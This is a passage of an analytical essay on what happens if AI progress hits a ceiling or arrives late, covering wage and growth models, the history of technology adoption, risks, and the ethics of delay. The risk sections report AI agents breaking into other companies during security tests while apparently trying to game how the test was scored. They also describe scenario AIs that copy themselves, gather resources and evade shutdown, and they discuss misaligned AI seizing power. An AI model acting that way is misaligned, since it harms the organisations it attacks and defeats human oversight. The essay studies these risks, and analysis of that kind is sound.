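While workers are scarce, automation pushes wages in two directions. Machines produce more of everything else, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but workers also crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. The first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later, so wages rise and then fall. Workers stop being scarce once there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone. Some people then do work that machines could do, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns.

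With ten units of capital per worker, the condition fails when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91 per cent. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, with σ at 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent as that share goes from 83 to 91 per cent.

### Is there a hardest human task?

If there is a most complex task that people can do, the frontier passes it in finite time. Machines can then do everything, and wages fall to A, the output of one unit of capital, however much people save. If there is no such limit, people always keep some tasks. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023, International Monetary Fund) gives the reasoning behind each view. The brain is a physical organ with finite capacity, which suggests a limit. But since the Industrial Revolution, workers who have lost tasks to machines have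 moved on to more complex ones, which suggests there may be no limit.

Even endless human work would not guarantee rising wages, because there must also be enough of it. Suppose that the frontier grows at a rate g, and that λ is a number that is small when very hard tasks are common (economists would say that the distribution of tasks has a thick tail). In the version that Korinek and Suh solve, the share of tasks left to people shrinks by a constant fraction, λg, each year. Wages rise for ever if

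λg < (A − ρ − δ)/η.

The right-hand side is the long-run growth rate of capital once nearly all tasks are automated. It is higher when capital is more productive (A) and lower when households are more impatient (ρ), machines wear out faster (δ), or households are more reluctant to give up consumption now for more later (η). Workers stay scarce only if capital accumulates faster than machines become able to do the remaining tasks.

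Korinek and Suh use A = 0.5, ρ = 0.04, δ = 0.1 and η = 2, which gives a limit of 0.36/2 = 18 per cent a year. They set σ at 0.5, which puts another turning point at half that rate, 9 per cent a year.

| Share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|
| Up to 9% | Rise, and faster automation makes them rise faster |
| 9% to 18% | Rise, but faster automation makes them rise more slowly |
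| More than 18% | Fall to A and stay there |

In the middle range, workers get richer while their share of total income shrinks towards zero. The published proposition has this share approaching one, but that must be an error, because wages grow more slowly than output in the paper's own formulas.

The 18 per cent limit is generous, since with the same numbers a fully automated economy would grow by 18 per cent a year. If A were 0.3, the limit would be 8 per cent.

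### Four simulated futures

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures that all start with machines able to do 61 per cent of tasks and workers receiving about two-thirds of income.

| Future | Tasks left to people | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never reach zero | Grows about 2% a year | Rise nearly as fast as output |
| AGI in 20 years | Reach zero after 20 years | Growth rises to 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
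| AGI in five years | Reach zero after five years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation, then a long tail | Fall quickly, then slowly, and never reach zero | Keeps growing after the burst | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

With the model's starting values, the wage falls by almost two-thirds in both AGI futures, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5. It collapses before machines can do every task, because too few human-only tasks remain to keep workers scarce.

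The fourth future is the most relevant to anyone who expects a high ceiling. AI quickly automates a large share of work, perhaps most office tasks, but a long tail of tasks remains for people, for instance because of law or custom. Wages collapse much as they do when AGI arrives in five years, because the economy has not yet built enough capital to make labour scarce. But capital keeps growing, and around year 9 workers become scarce again and their pay begins to rise. In year 5, nobody could tell from wages alone whether AI was about to take over the remaining tasks or had already reached its ceiling.

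### Never, without a stall

In the business-as-usual future, AI keeps improving for ever but never becomes AGI. The frontier rises exponentially, and machines take over more tasks every year. People start with 39 per cent of tasks and still have about 14 per cent after a century and 5 per cent after two. Benchmark results would never go flat, so a set of scenarios in which AGI never arrives only if progress stalls would leave this future out.

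Growth never speeds up either. With these numbers, the economy grows at λg/(1 − σ) = 0.01/0.5, or 2 per cent a year. It would grow faster if machines took over tasks faster, up to the 9 per cent turning point, but the simulation keeps the rate of takeover at 1 per cent. Output therefore keeps growing much as it did in the twentieth century, even while progress at the frontier is astonishing.

Korinek's 2023 article turns three of these futures into a scenario set for policymakers, leaving out the burst of automation. He wrote that he was highly uncertain but put the probability of each scenario above 10 per cent. Because these are lower bounds, up to 70 per cent of the probability could lie outside the set. The set includes no scenario in which AGI takes forty years. He advised governments to test their tax systems, financial rules and safety nets against all three scenarios, and suggested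 starting a small basic income that they could increase if necessary.

### Scarce minerals, training data and the value of a worker

Korinek and Suh's result for endless work depends on there being no important input in fixed supply. When they add one, such as land or certain minerals, and give its owners 10 per cent of income, wages in the business-as-usual future peak after about ten years. Labour stops being scarce after 25, even though there are always harder tasks left to automate. The fixed supply lowers the return on new machines, so people stop building them and capital no longer keeps ahead of automation. Automated research might offset this by raising productivity, but Korinek and Suh did not model the two together.

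The tail of tasks that machines do badly might also shrink because people work on them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) analyses an economy in which doing a task generates data that machines can learn from. If tasks are complements, workers move to the tasks that machines do badly for lack of data. This may help wages at first, but the work produces the missing data, and in the long run wages stagnate.

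AGI might not make workers poorer, however. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) concludes that average wages would be higher after AGI than before it. A worker would still save the economy the computation a machine would need to do the same job, and would earn the value of that computation. Restrepo cites estimates that the economy's computers can perform at most about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so today's total computing power equals that of at most 1,000 to 100,000 brains. That total could grow enormously, and human work would then be a tiny part of it.

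Restrepo agrees with Korinek and Suh that labour's share of income goes to zero after full automation, but they disagree about what happens to wages. Korinek and Suh's main model holds productivity fixed, which makes a wage collapse more likely. When they let machines do research as well, productivity can grow explosively and raise wages. The prediction that workers would receive a shrinking share of a larger economy is therefore better supported than the prediction that their pay would collapse.

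### Growth when AI has stopped improving

If AI hits a lasting ceiling, the automation frontier stops moving, and in Korinek and Suh's model growth ends soon afterwards. If the frontier froze at its starting point, wages could rise only about 7 per cent more before further saving was no longer worthwhile for households.

That outcome is partly built in, because automation and the investment it attracts are the only sources of growth in their main model. But there is historical evidence for something similar. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated what would have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. About 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 (the output growth that additional workers and capital don't explain) would have disappeared. Improving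 machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little growth, because the tasks that only people do limit output. Jones and Tonetti mark the draft as preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated and when, so the exact figure deserves little trust.

Automation would continue for years after AI reached a ceiling, because firms would need that time to put the existing systems to use. Factory electrification is the usual example. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. But the economic historian Paul David (1990) found that in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes, and 8 per cent of those in towns and cities, had electric lighting. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer,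 and ChatGPT*.

Steam factories were built on several floors around one large engine, which drove every machine through belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor brought little gain. The large gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had built new factories around many small motors and could arrange machines in the order of the work. A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every other procedure may be at the same stage as a factory that had only replaced its engine.

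David (1989) himself warned against taking the analogy between electricity and computers too literally. Electricity also became much cheaper during those forty years, so its history reflects improvement as well as diffusion. Under a lasting ceiling, AI might still become cheaper, but its abilities would not improve.

AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, as saying that AI could stop at the level of o3 and Gemini 2.5, the leading models of that April, and still bring a decade of major changes to medicine, law, education and coding. AEI adds that most optimistic forecasts from banks and consultancies don't assume AGI, and that in some, AI doubles productivity growth over a decade. American growth might then be about 3 per cent, compared with official long-run forecasts of under 2 per cent.

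A rough calculation gives a smaller number. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate that in mid-2026 AI was relevant to tasks making up 14 per cent of work, and that people used it for about a tenth of those tasks. They estimate that AI raised productivity by roughly 35 per cent on the tasks where people used it. If AI stopped improving and people used it for all the relevant tasks, output would rise by about 0.14 × 0.35 × 0.6, or 3 per cent, since labour receives about 60 per cent of income. Korinek and colleagues call the 14 per cent conservative. If existing AI could help with half of all work, near the top of the range they consider, the gain would be about 10 per cent.

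Over twenty years, that adds between 0.15 and 0.5 percentage points to annual growth. More investment would raise the figure, as would reorganisation of the kind that transformed factories. But this is a one-time gain, and once firms have absorbed everything the frozen systems can do, growth has to come from something else.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's economic effects will take decades to unfold. They expect the pace to be limited by how fast people, organisations and institutions can change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

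In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied that individual professionals, including doctors, had already adopted chatbots very quickly. Another objection is that an AI system able to do a whole job would require much less reorganisation than a tool, because a manager could instruct it like a new employee. AI companies could also automate their own research without waiting for hospitals or schools to adopt AI.

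The data support part of each view. In American census surveys from late 2025, cited by Korinek and colleagues, 18 per cent of firms used AI. These firms employed 32 per cent of workers, and workers used generative AI in their own tasks at 23 per cent of firms. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. That is fast compared with electric motors, but the share counts every firm that uses AI, however little. On Korinek and colleagues' estimates, AI was involved in only about 1.4 per cent of all work in mid-2026 (a tenth of 14 per cent).

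If AI capability hits a lasting ceiling, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument becomes stronger, because their critics rely mostly on what future AI could do, and AI that can replace a whole employee may never appear. If such AI arrives late, both sides could be right at different times, with decades of slow adjustment to weak AI followed by a sudden change.

### When better AI arrives late

On path B from the invented histories, transformative AI arrives in 2055, after firms have spent decades reorganising around weaker systems. That reorganisation could make the final transition faster or slower.

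AI may spread more slowly because firms are reluctant to give up what they already have. *Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses census records from 1850 to 1880 to study how American flour and lumber mills moved from water to steam power. A steam engine made a large mill cheaper to run but was expensive to buy and maintain. The paper estimates that switching cost a mill about two months of revenue, and that around 90 per cent of this came from giving up dams and other works attached to the mill, which were difficult to resell.

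New firms only partly solved this problem, though they had nothing to abandon. New mills were four times as likely to use steam as existing water-powered ones, but many small newcomers still chose water because it was cheaper to start with. By the time some of them had grown enough for steam to suit them, they had a dam of their own. Attachment to water power slowed the spread of steam even though only 2 per cent of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850. Counties with poor sites for water power adopted steam sooner, and their output grew faster.

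On path B, a company founded in 2040 would design its work around AI that needs supervision, hiring supervisors, writing contracts that name the person responsible, and buying software that pauses for approval. By 2055 it would have invested in this way of working and might be reluctant to abandon it. Governments might also have passed laws requiring a human signature on medical or legal decisions, and the people who sign would have a reason to defend those laws.

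There are also reasons to expect a faster transition. Hornbeck and colleagues simulated a new technology that was cheap to start using. They found that it would have spread rapidly even with the same switching costs, because small new firms would have chosen it from the beginning. AI that firms rent over the internet is much closer to that technology than to a steam engine. A company that already sends its documents to an AI service might only need to select a newer model.

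Hardware could also help. In another of Korinek and Suh's extensions, chips for newly automated tasks are scarce at first, so people keep doing those tasks until companies have built enough. An economy that had spent decades building data centres for weaker AI might already have the chips. This advantage would shrink if the breakthrough came from a design that needed different hardware. Robots would also take time to build, so physical work would probably change later than office work.

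The arguments for a fast transition seem stronger for digital work. Supervisors, contracts and approval steps are easier to abandon than a dam, unless the law requires them. Such requirements could slow the transition far more in medicine than in advertising, for example.

A late transition could also be harsher for workers. In Korinek and Suh's main model, full automation brings the wage down to the same level whenever it happens. If wages had first grown by 2 per cent a year for thirty years, they would fall by about 80 per cent, compared with 64 per cent from today's level. Owners of capital would gain enormously, and the additional output would be enough to compensate workers if governments redistributed it.

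### What would look the same for decades

Adoption rates, wages, employment and output would be the same on paths B and C until progress resumed in 2045, as long as people behaved the same way on both. Firms would be learning to use the same systems. Rising productivity in 2040 would not be evidence that AI was improving again, because it might come from reorganisation that began in 2030.

Aggregate growth would also be a poor signal if AI did not stall. Jones and Tonetti project that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth will reach only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Growth is limited because total output depends on its "weak links", the tasks that people still do and that improve slowly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) likewise concludes that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these links. An economist who saw growth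 of about 2.5 per cent in 2070 would have little reason to think it unusual, and could easily mistake steady automation for a ceiling.

When Jones and Tonetti instead assume that the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, output explodes around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) considers even this too slow. It expects automation to come sooner, and therefore growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones's fastest case. Both of these paths would eventually be obvious in the statistics, but the slow ones would be harder to recognise.

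Korinek and colleagues show the same problem over a shorter period. In their three scenarios, the American economy grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 per cent in 2030, but almost all the divergence comes after 2027. They note that the muted labour-market effects so far are consistent with both a small lasting impact and the start of an extreme one. Growth of 15 per cent in 2030 would rule out a stall, but growth of 2.4 per cent would leave late arrival, a ceiling and slow diffusion all possible.

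Employment might change even later than growth, because jobs combine many tasks. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats a job as fully automated only when machines can do all of its core tasks. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, and a job's τ core tasks are independent, the chance that machines can do the whole job is β^τ. For a job with ten core tasks, this chance is 0.1 per cent when machines can do half of all tasks, 35 per cent when they can do nine-tenths, and 90 per cent when they can do 99 per cent. Tasks in a real job tend to resemble one another, so some jobs would be fully automated much sooner. Even so, steady employment would not show that AI had stopped short of the threshold.

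Korinek's 2023 article recommends tracking technical benchmarks, investment in AI, adoption and economic statistics together. Of these, only investment might differ between the two paths during a stall, if investors on path B expected the breakthrough. Their expectations would also affect share prices and long-term interest rates. But investors on path C could wrongly expect a breakthrough too, and then investment and prices would be the same on both paths.

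## How would the risks and the losses differ?

Until progress resumes on path B in 2045, people on paths B and C would face the same dangers from AI. After that, people on path B would face a much greater danger and might gain a much greater benefit, while people on path C would have neither. Which path is better depends on how safe the late arrival would be and on how much people who don't yet exist should count.

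### Dangers that need no further progress

AI could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability, according to the Government Office for Science. Its June 2026 report lists risks from cyberattacks, scientific abilities that people could misuse, AI systems that operate outside human control, and human dependence on AI. It cites a 2025 press release from Anthropic as evidence that AI already adds substantially to the risk of severe misuse.

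The harm can vary a lot at the same level of capability. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" have equally capable AI, but "Slow Burn" scores 4 out of 5 for security and "Open Frontier" scores 2. In "Slow Burn", attacks that use AI are common, but defenders also use AI to find and fix weaknesses and generally keep up. In "Open Frontier", anyone can download systems nearly as good as the best and remove their safeguards. AI can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and attackers are usually ahead.

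A lasting ceiling would make misuse cheaper over time. If chips keep becoming 1.28 times as energy-efficient each year, running a given model will take about a fiftieth of the electricity after 16 years, so criminals could afford what only governments could afford before. But AI would also stop becoming more capable, so defenders could keep repairing software until there were few weaknesses left for it to find. Biological attacks would be harder to defend against, because nobody can repair the human immune system in the same way.

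AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, have already acted outside their authority. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. In the larger incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Both companies were testing hacking skills, so these incidents are poor evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary office work. But they show that an AI far from able to take over the world can still attack a company.

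A ceiling would probably weaken the companies that lead AI development, because their rivals would have time to catch up. The Government Office for Science expects a few large firms to dominate the frontier until 2030, but in both of its low-capability scenarios the gap between private and openly available systems narrows. Governments could still use AI to concentrate power. Reading every citizen's messages doesn't require the world's best AI, and a system that had stopped improving would be good enough for decades. In "Open Frontier", China also gains power over the many countries that have built their infrastructure on its systems.

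Dependence would grow as AI spread. In "Slow Burn", many young people rely on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance. In "Augmented Growth", where AI is more capable, many workers lose skills and struggle when the systems fail. A country that had spent forty years running its hospitals with AI might not be able to run them without it.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish sudden existential catastrophes from ones that build up over time, such as gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of their society. They discuss gradual disempowerment in an economy that transformative AI already runs. It seems less likely under a low capability ceiling, because people would still have to do the work that AI couldn't.

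### The danger that a ceiling would remove

To take over the world, a misaligned AI system would have to outwit or overpower every government, army and company that tried to stop it. If AI never becomes that capable, misaligned systems could still cause blackouts, thefts and deaths, but people would probably regain control. Something like this happens in "Open Frontier", where rogue systems coordinate vast numbers of copies, gather resources and evade shutdown, yet governments and markets are still working in 2030.

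However, some ceilings might not remove the danger of takeover, because AI could meet only one half of Ord's threshold. If slow laboratory experiments kept science from doubling its pace, AI could stay below the threshold for ever and still be able to seize power. People would then face the worst risk of transformative AI without getting its main benefit.

Late arrival only postpones the danger. The risk in 2055 might be much smaller than it would have been in 2033, about the same, or larger.

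### What delay buys

Delay exposes the world to other dangers for longer, so it is worthwhile only if it makes the eventual arrival safer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares two kinds of risk. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having large nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes from a single step, here the launch of AGI. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a greater proportion than that year's state risk lowers it.

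Suppose that launching transformative AI in 2033 would carry a 20 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, that other existential risks total 0.1 per cent a year, and that a successful launch would end those other risks. The table compares that launch with one in 2055. All the figures are invented.

| Launch | Yearly fall in AI risk, as a share of what remains | AI risk at launch | Chance that humanity gets through |
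|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | – | 20% | 80% |
| 2055 | none | 20% | 78% |
| 2055 | 1% | 16% | 82% |
| 2055 | 10% | 2% | 96% |

The value of the delay depends almost entirely on how fast safety work progresses during it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects moderate progress before AGI exists, because until then safety researchers can only study weaker systems and develop theories. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own research, so he expects rapid progress for months or perhaps a year or two. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before fully deploying it. If he is right, delaying AGI's arrival by a year improves safety less than pausing for a year once it exists.

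The cause of the delay also matters. If AI progress stalls for lack of electricity and later resumes with the same methods, sixteen years of research on how those methods go wrong will still be useful. If it stalls because language models have reached their limit, the breakthrough will probably come from a different kind of system, and much of the research might not apply to it.

Institutions could use the extra time to write laws, train inspectors and negotiate treaties. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a forum summary of his views, Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but if progress is gradual, they will later only need to look at what existing systems can do.

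This argument works best if AI improves slowly but steadily. On path B, voters would instead see sixteen years of almost no change, followed by at most ten years of visible progress before the threshold. By 2045, many politicians would have spent their whole careers hearing that AI had peaked.

### What delay can worsen

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a deliberate pause could backfire, and several apply to a stall from any cause. One is an overhang, which builds up if hardware and algorithms improve while AI capabilities stand still. When progress resumed, developers could scale up suddenly. On path B, the same amount of electricity could power about fifty times as much computation in 2045 as in 2029. In an extreme case, ordinary consumer hardware could run superintelligence, and nobody could govern its use. The overhang would be largest if the stall came from a missing idea. If it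 came from a shortage of chips or power, developers would already be using most of what they could get.

Cheaper computation would also let more groups build transformative AI. In 2033, perhaps five companies could afford it, and their governments could supervise them. In 2055, there might be fifty, in many more countries. Fifty parties might be unable to agree on a treaty that five could sign, and one careless developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

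People might also stop paying attention. Bostrom warns that if calls for a pause go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, those who gave the warnings lose credibility, and a long stall could have the same effect. Funding could disappear too. In both of the Government Office for Science's low-capability scenarios, cuts in investment hold back safety research. This matters a great deal in the table, where the delay would make the world slightly less safe if AI risk stopped falling.

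Delay could also change who leads. The Government Office for Science expects slower progress to make China more likely to overtake the United States, with enormous implications if China then develops transformative AI. It is unclear whether this would make a catastrophe more likely. The Centre for Future Generations points out that a developer with a large lead has more time to work on alignment, so if two rivals draw level, both may cut corners. But evenly matched rivals may find it easier to agree on limits, since neither would have to give up an advantage.

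On balance, delay probably helps if safety research continues throughout. Even the 1 per cent yearly improvement in the table slightly outweighs 22 years of other risks. Another AI winter, in which safety researchers lost their funding along with other AI researchers, would be the least useful kind of delay.

### An alignment rule that suits a ceiling

One of the Centre for Future Generations' nine yes-or-no questions is whether "scalable alignment" exists. The term means a known method that reliably makes AI systems share their developer's goals, even when the systems are too capable for people to give them accurate feedback.

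One of the pairings the Centre used to rule out combinations is a "no" to both this question and the one about automated AI research. It reasoned that AI is less likely to become highly capable and agentic if it hasn't automated AI research, which makes scalable alignment "a less critical concern". The pairing covers a quarter of the 512 possible combinations. If all of these were removed, the only slow-progress worlds left would be those in which somebody has solved alignment, but the Centre presumably meant that its scenarios needn't track alignment when progress is slow.

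This rule makes sense under a lasting ceiling, because if people can always judge what AI does, nobody needs a method for when they can't. Under late arrival, the same pair of answers describes the years when alignment research would be most useful. On path B, both answers would be "no" in 2040, fifteen years before transformative AI, and researchers would still have time to find a method.

A defender of the rule could fairly reply that the lack of a method would do little harm in the few years the scenarios cover. But the Centre wanted questions that bear on important decisions, such as safety research priorities, and whether to keep funding alignment research during a stall is one of those decisions. The Centre also stopped updating its scenarios in April 2025, more than a year before agents broke into real companies during tests. A stall at the level of those agents would still leave plenty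 of ordinary alignment work to do.

### Delay costs little beside "never"

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by waiting to settle other stars. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. If advanced civilisations instead used the energy of stars to run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

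Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of losing the whole future should take priority over speed, although these figures seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could change the date of settlement by only years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

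Path B reaches the threshold 22 years after path A, where AI never stalls. By this reckoning, the delay loses about 22 billionths of a billion-year future. If humanity never settled the stars, it would lose nearly all of that future. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers who use Bostrom's phrase typically mean the loss from failed expansion, although he coined it for the loss from delay.

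The comparison would hold even if settling other galaxies were impossible, though the absolute numbers would be far smaller. If humanity stayed on Earth and lasted a million years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth ten thousand years of delay.

Discounting is a more serious objection. If a benefit counts for 3 per cent less with each year of delay, a 22-year delay loses almost half of the future's value, which is no longer trivial compared with losing all of it. Bostrom thinks his conclusion would survive some discounting, and notes that utilitarians usually reject discounting in ethics because a person's suffering matters just as much in 2200 as in 2030. Economists mostly discount for other reasons, such as expecting future people to be richer, and these don't show that a future life is worth less.

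### Is a ceiling an existential catastrophe?

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* treats permanent stagnation as one kind of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. In one version, progress levels off somewhat above today's level but far below that maximum.

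By Bostrom's measure, a ceiling on AI that lasted 200 years would be only a brief delay, not a permanent plateau, even if it outlasted every plan people had made.

The loss from a ceiling also depends on its cause. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that no computer could ever match a human mind, a ceiling wouldn't destroy any potential, because the potential people had imagined never existed. That would be a disappointment but hardly a catastrophe. A permanent government ban on technology that would have worked well would be a much clearer case of destroyed potential. Bostrom warned in a 2026 paper that a short pause could turn into such a ban.

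Even a permanent ceiling on AI might not cause permanent stagnation, because people could still invent things. They might reach technological maturity after ten thousand years instead of a hundred. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, have suggested that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity handle the eventual arrival of superintelligence. Such people might also do much of the science that AI would otherwise have done. Bostrom's lower estimate of 10²³ people doesn't depend on machine minds.

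A ceiling on AI alone would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent, if better AI had been possible, and if humanity had no other way to keep advancing. The last condition is the most doubtful. In Korinek and Suh's main model, growth ends soon after automation stops, but the model largely assumes this result. Human researchers might instead keep making slow progress, which could add up to a great deal over a million years.

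### Whether standing still is safe

A civilisation that stopped developing might also destroy itself with what it already had. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give each level of technology *A* a hazard rate δ(*A*), which is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe that people cause. The chance that civilisation never suffers one is

S∞ = exp(−∫₀^∞ δ(Aₜ) dt).

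The integral adds up the hazard over all future time. If technology permanently stops advancing at a level that carries any hazard, the total is infinite and humanity cannot survive indefinitely. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for ten thousand.

Survival is possible if later technology is safer. For example, humanity might spend a century at each level of technology, with each level half as dangerous as the one before. If the risk started at 0.1 per cent a year, the total hazard would be 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, or 0.2, so the chance of survival would be e^−0.2, about 82 per cent. Moving twice as fast would cut the time at each level to fifty years, which would raise the chance to about 90 per cent.

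The obvious question is why later technology should be safer. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that people who believe we live in a temporary "time of perils" mostly assert this without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply with a version of the model in which society chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. Consumption is *C* = *Ax*, where *x* is the fraction of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and the hazard rate is

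δ = δ̄ A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where δ̄ is a positive constant. If α is 1 and β is 2, and technology doubles, people can halve *x* and consume exactly as much as before. The hazard also halves, since 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. As people get richer, they care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive, so they spend more on safety. The hazard therefore rises at first and later falls, provided that the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough.

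Aschenbrenner warned in his original draft that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. He also found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, criticised that draft for treating safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. Another commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2020 forum discussion, calls his criticisms persuasive. States build dangerous weapons largely because they fear one another, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that sufficiently extreme policy failures could make faster growth more dangerous. Their simpler model, which leaves out policy, doesn't assume a wise world government, but it does assume that later technology is safer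 for some other reason.

Transition risk, such as the risk from launching misaligned AI, fits their argument less well. If each new technology is a one-off gamble, speeding up only brings the gamble forward, while stopping avoids it. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive. They explain, in a passage from this version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that very fast growth can raise transition risk, but that some growth is safer than none as long as the world has any state risk.

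The model speeds up or slows down all technology together, so it can't show whether a ceiling on AI alone would be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that encouraging vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens might well reduce risk more than changing the pace of all research. A ceiling on AI would leave the world exposed for longer if AI is more like vaccines, but it would protect people while other technologies made them safer if AI is more like engineered pathogens. AI is probably some of both, since a system that designs vaccines could also help design pathogens.

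### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom's 2003 argument gives great weight to people who might never exist. Many people think that failing to create a happy person harms nobody, so they would count only people alive now. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. AI that arrives in 2150 would benefit almost nobody alive today, so on this view it is hardly better than AI that never arrives.

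The table shows how differently the two views treat the same dates. Its last column uses the assumption in Bostrom's 2026 paper that one person in forty dies each year. In reality fewer people would die at first and more later, so the figures for distant dates are too high.

| Transformative AI arrives in | Share of a billion-year future that passes before then | Share of people alive in 2026 who are still alive |
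|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 0.0000007% | 84% |
| 2055 | 0.000003% | 48% |
| 2126 | 0.00001% | 8% |
| 2226 | 0.00002% | 0.7% |
| Never | All of it | None |

For Bostrom's 2003 argument, the great divide is between 2226 and "never". For people alive now, it falls somewhere in the next hundred years.

His 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view and asks how much risk it would be worth taking to get superintelligence. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

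(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The figure is so high mainly because 1,400 is so much larger than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

This comparison is between launching at once and never launching. To study delay, Bostrom lets the risk fall from its starting level *p*₀ at a rate *r*, while people die at a rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it. The best time to wait is

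t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is about nine years.

The two views can lead to sharply different conclusions about the 2033 and 2055 launches in the earlier table. Launching in 2033 at 20 per cent risk gives people alive that year an average of 1,120 more years. If they wait until 2055 and the risk falls to 2 per cent, they get about 810, because roughly two-fifths of them die first. But waiting raises humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 96 per cent, so it would be much better by the 2003 argument. Under a permanent ceiling, people alive in 2033 would average 40 more years. Late arrival is therefore a loss for people alive now, but it leaves them far better off than a ceiling would, as long as it comes within their lifetimes.

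If other medical research slowed ageing, most people alive now could live long enough to wait for safer AI. Bostrom considers this more plausible if AGI is decades away. In his example, if the rate of age-related decline were about to drop by 90 per cent, launching in 50 years might make sense, because fewer people would die during that wait than die in ten years now. He also notes that an 80-year-old with heart disease has much less time to wait than a healthy student, and that someone in misery has less to lose by gambling on an early launch.

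In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. And he argues that nobody should take such a risk for all of humanity without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's people, a subject Bostrom doesn't discuss.

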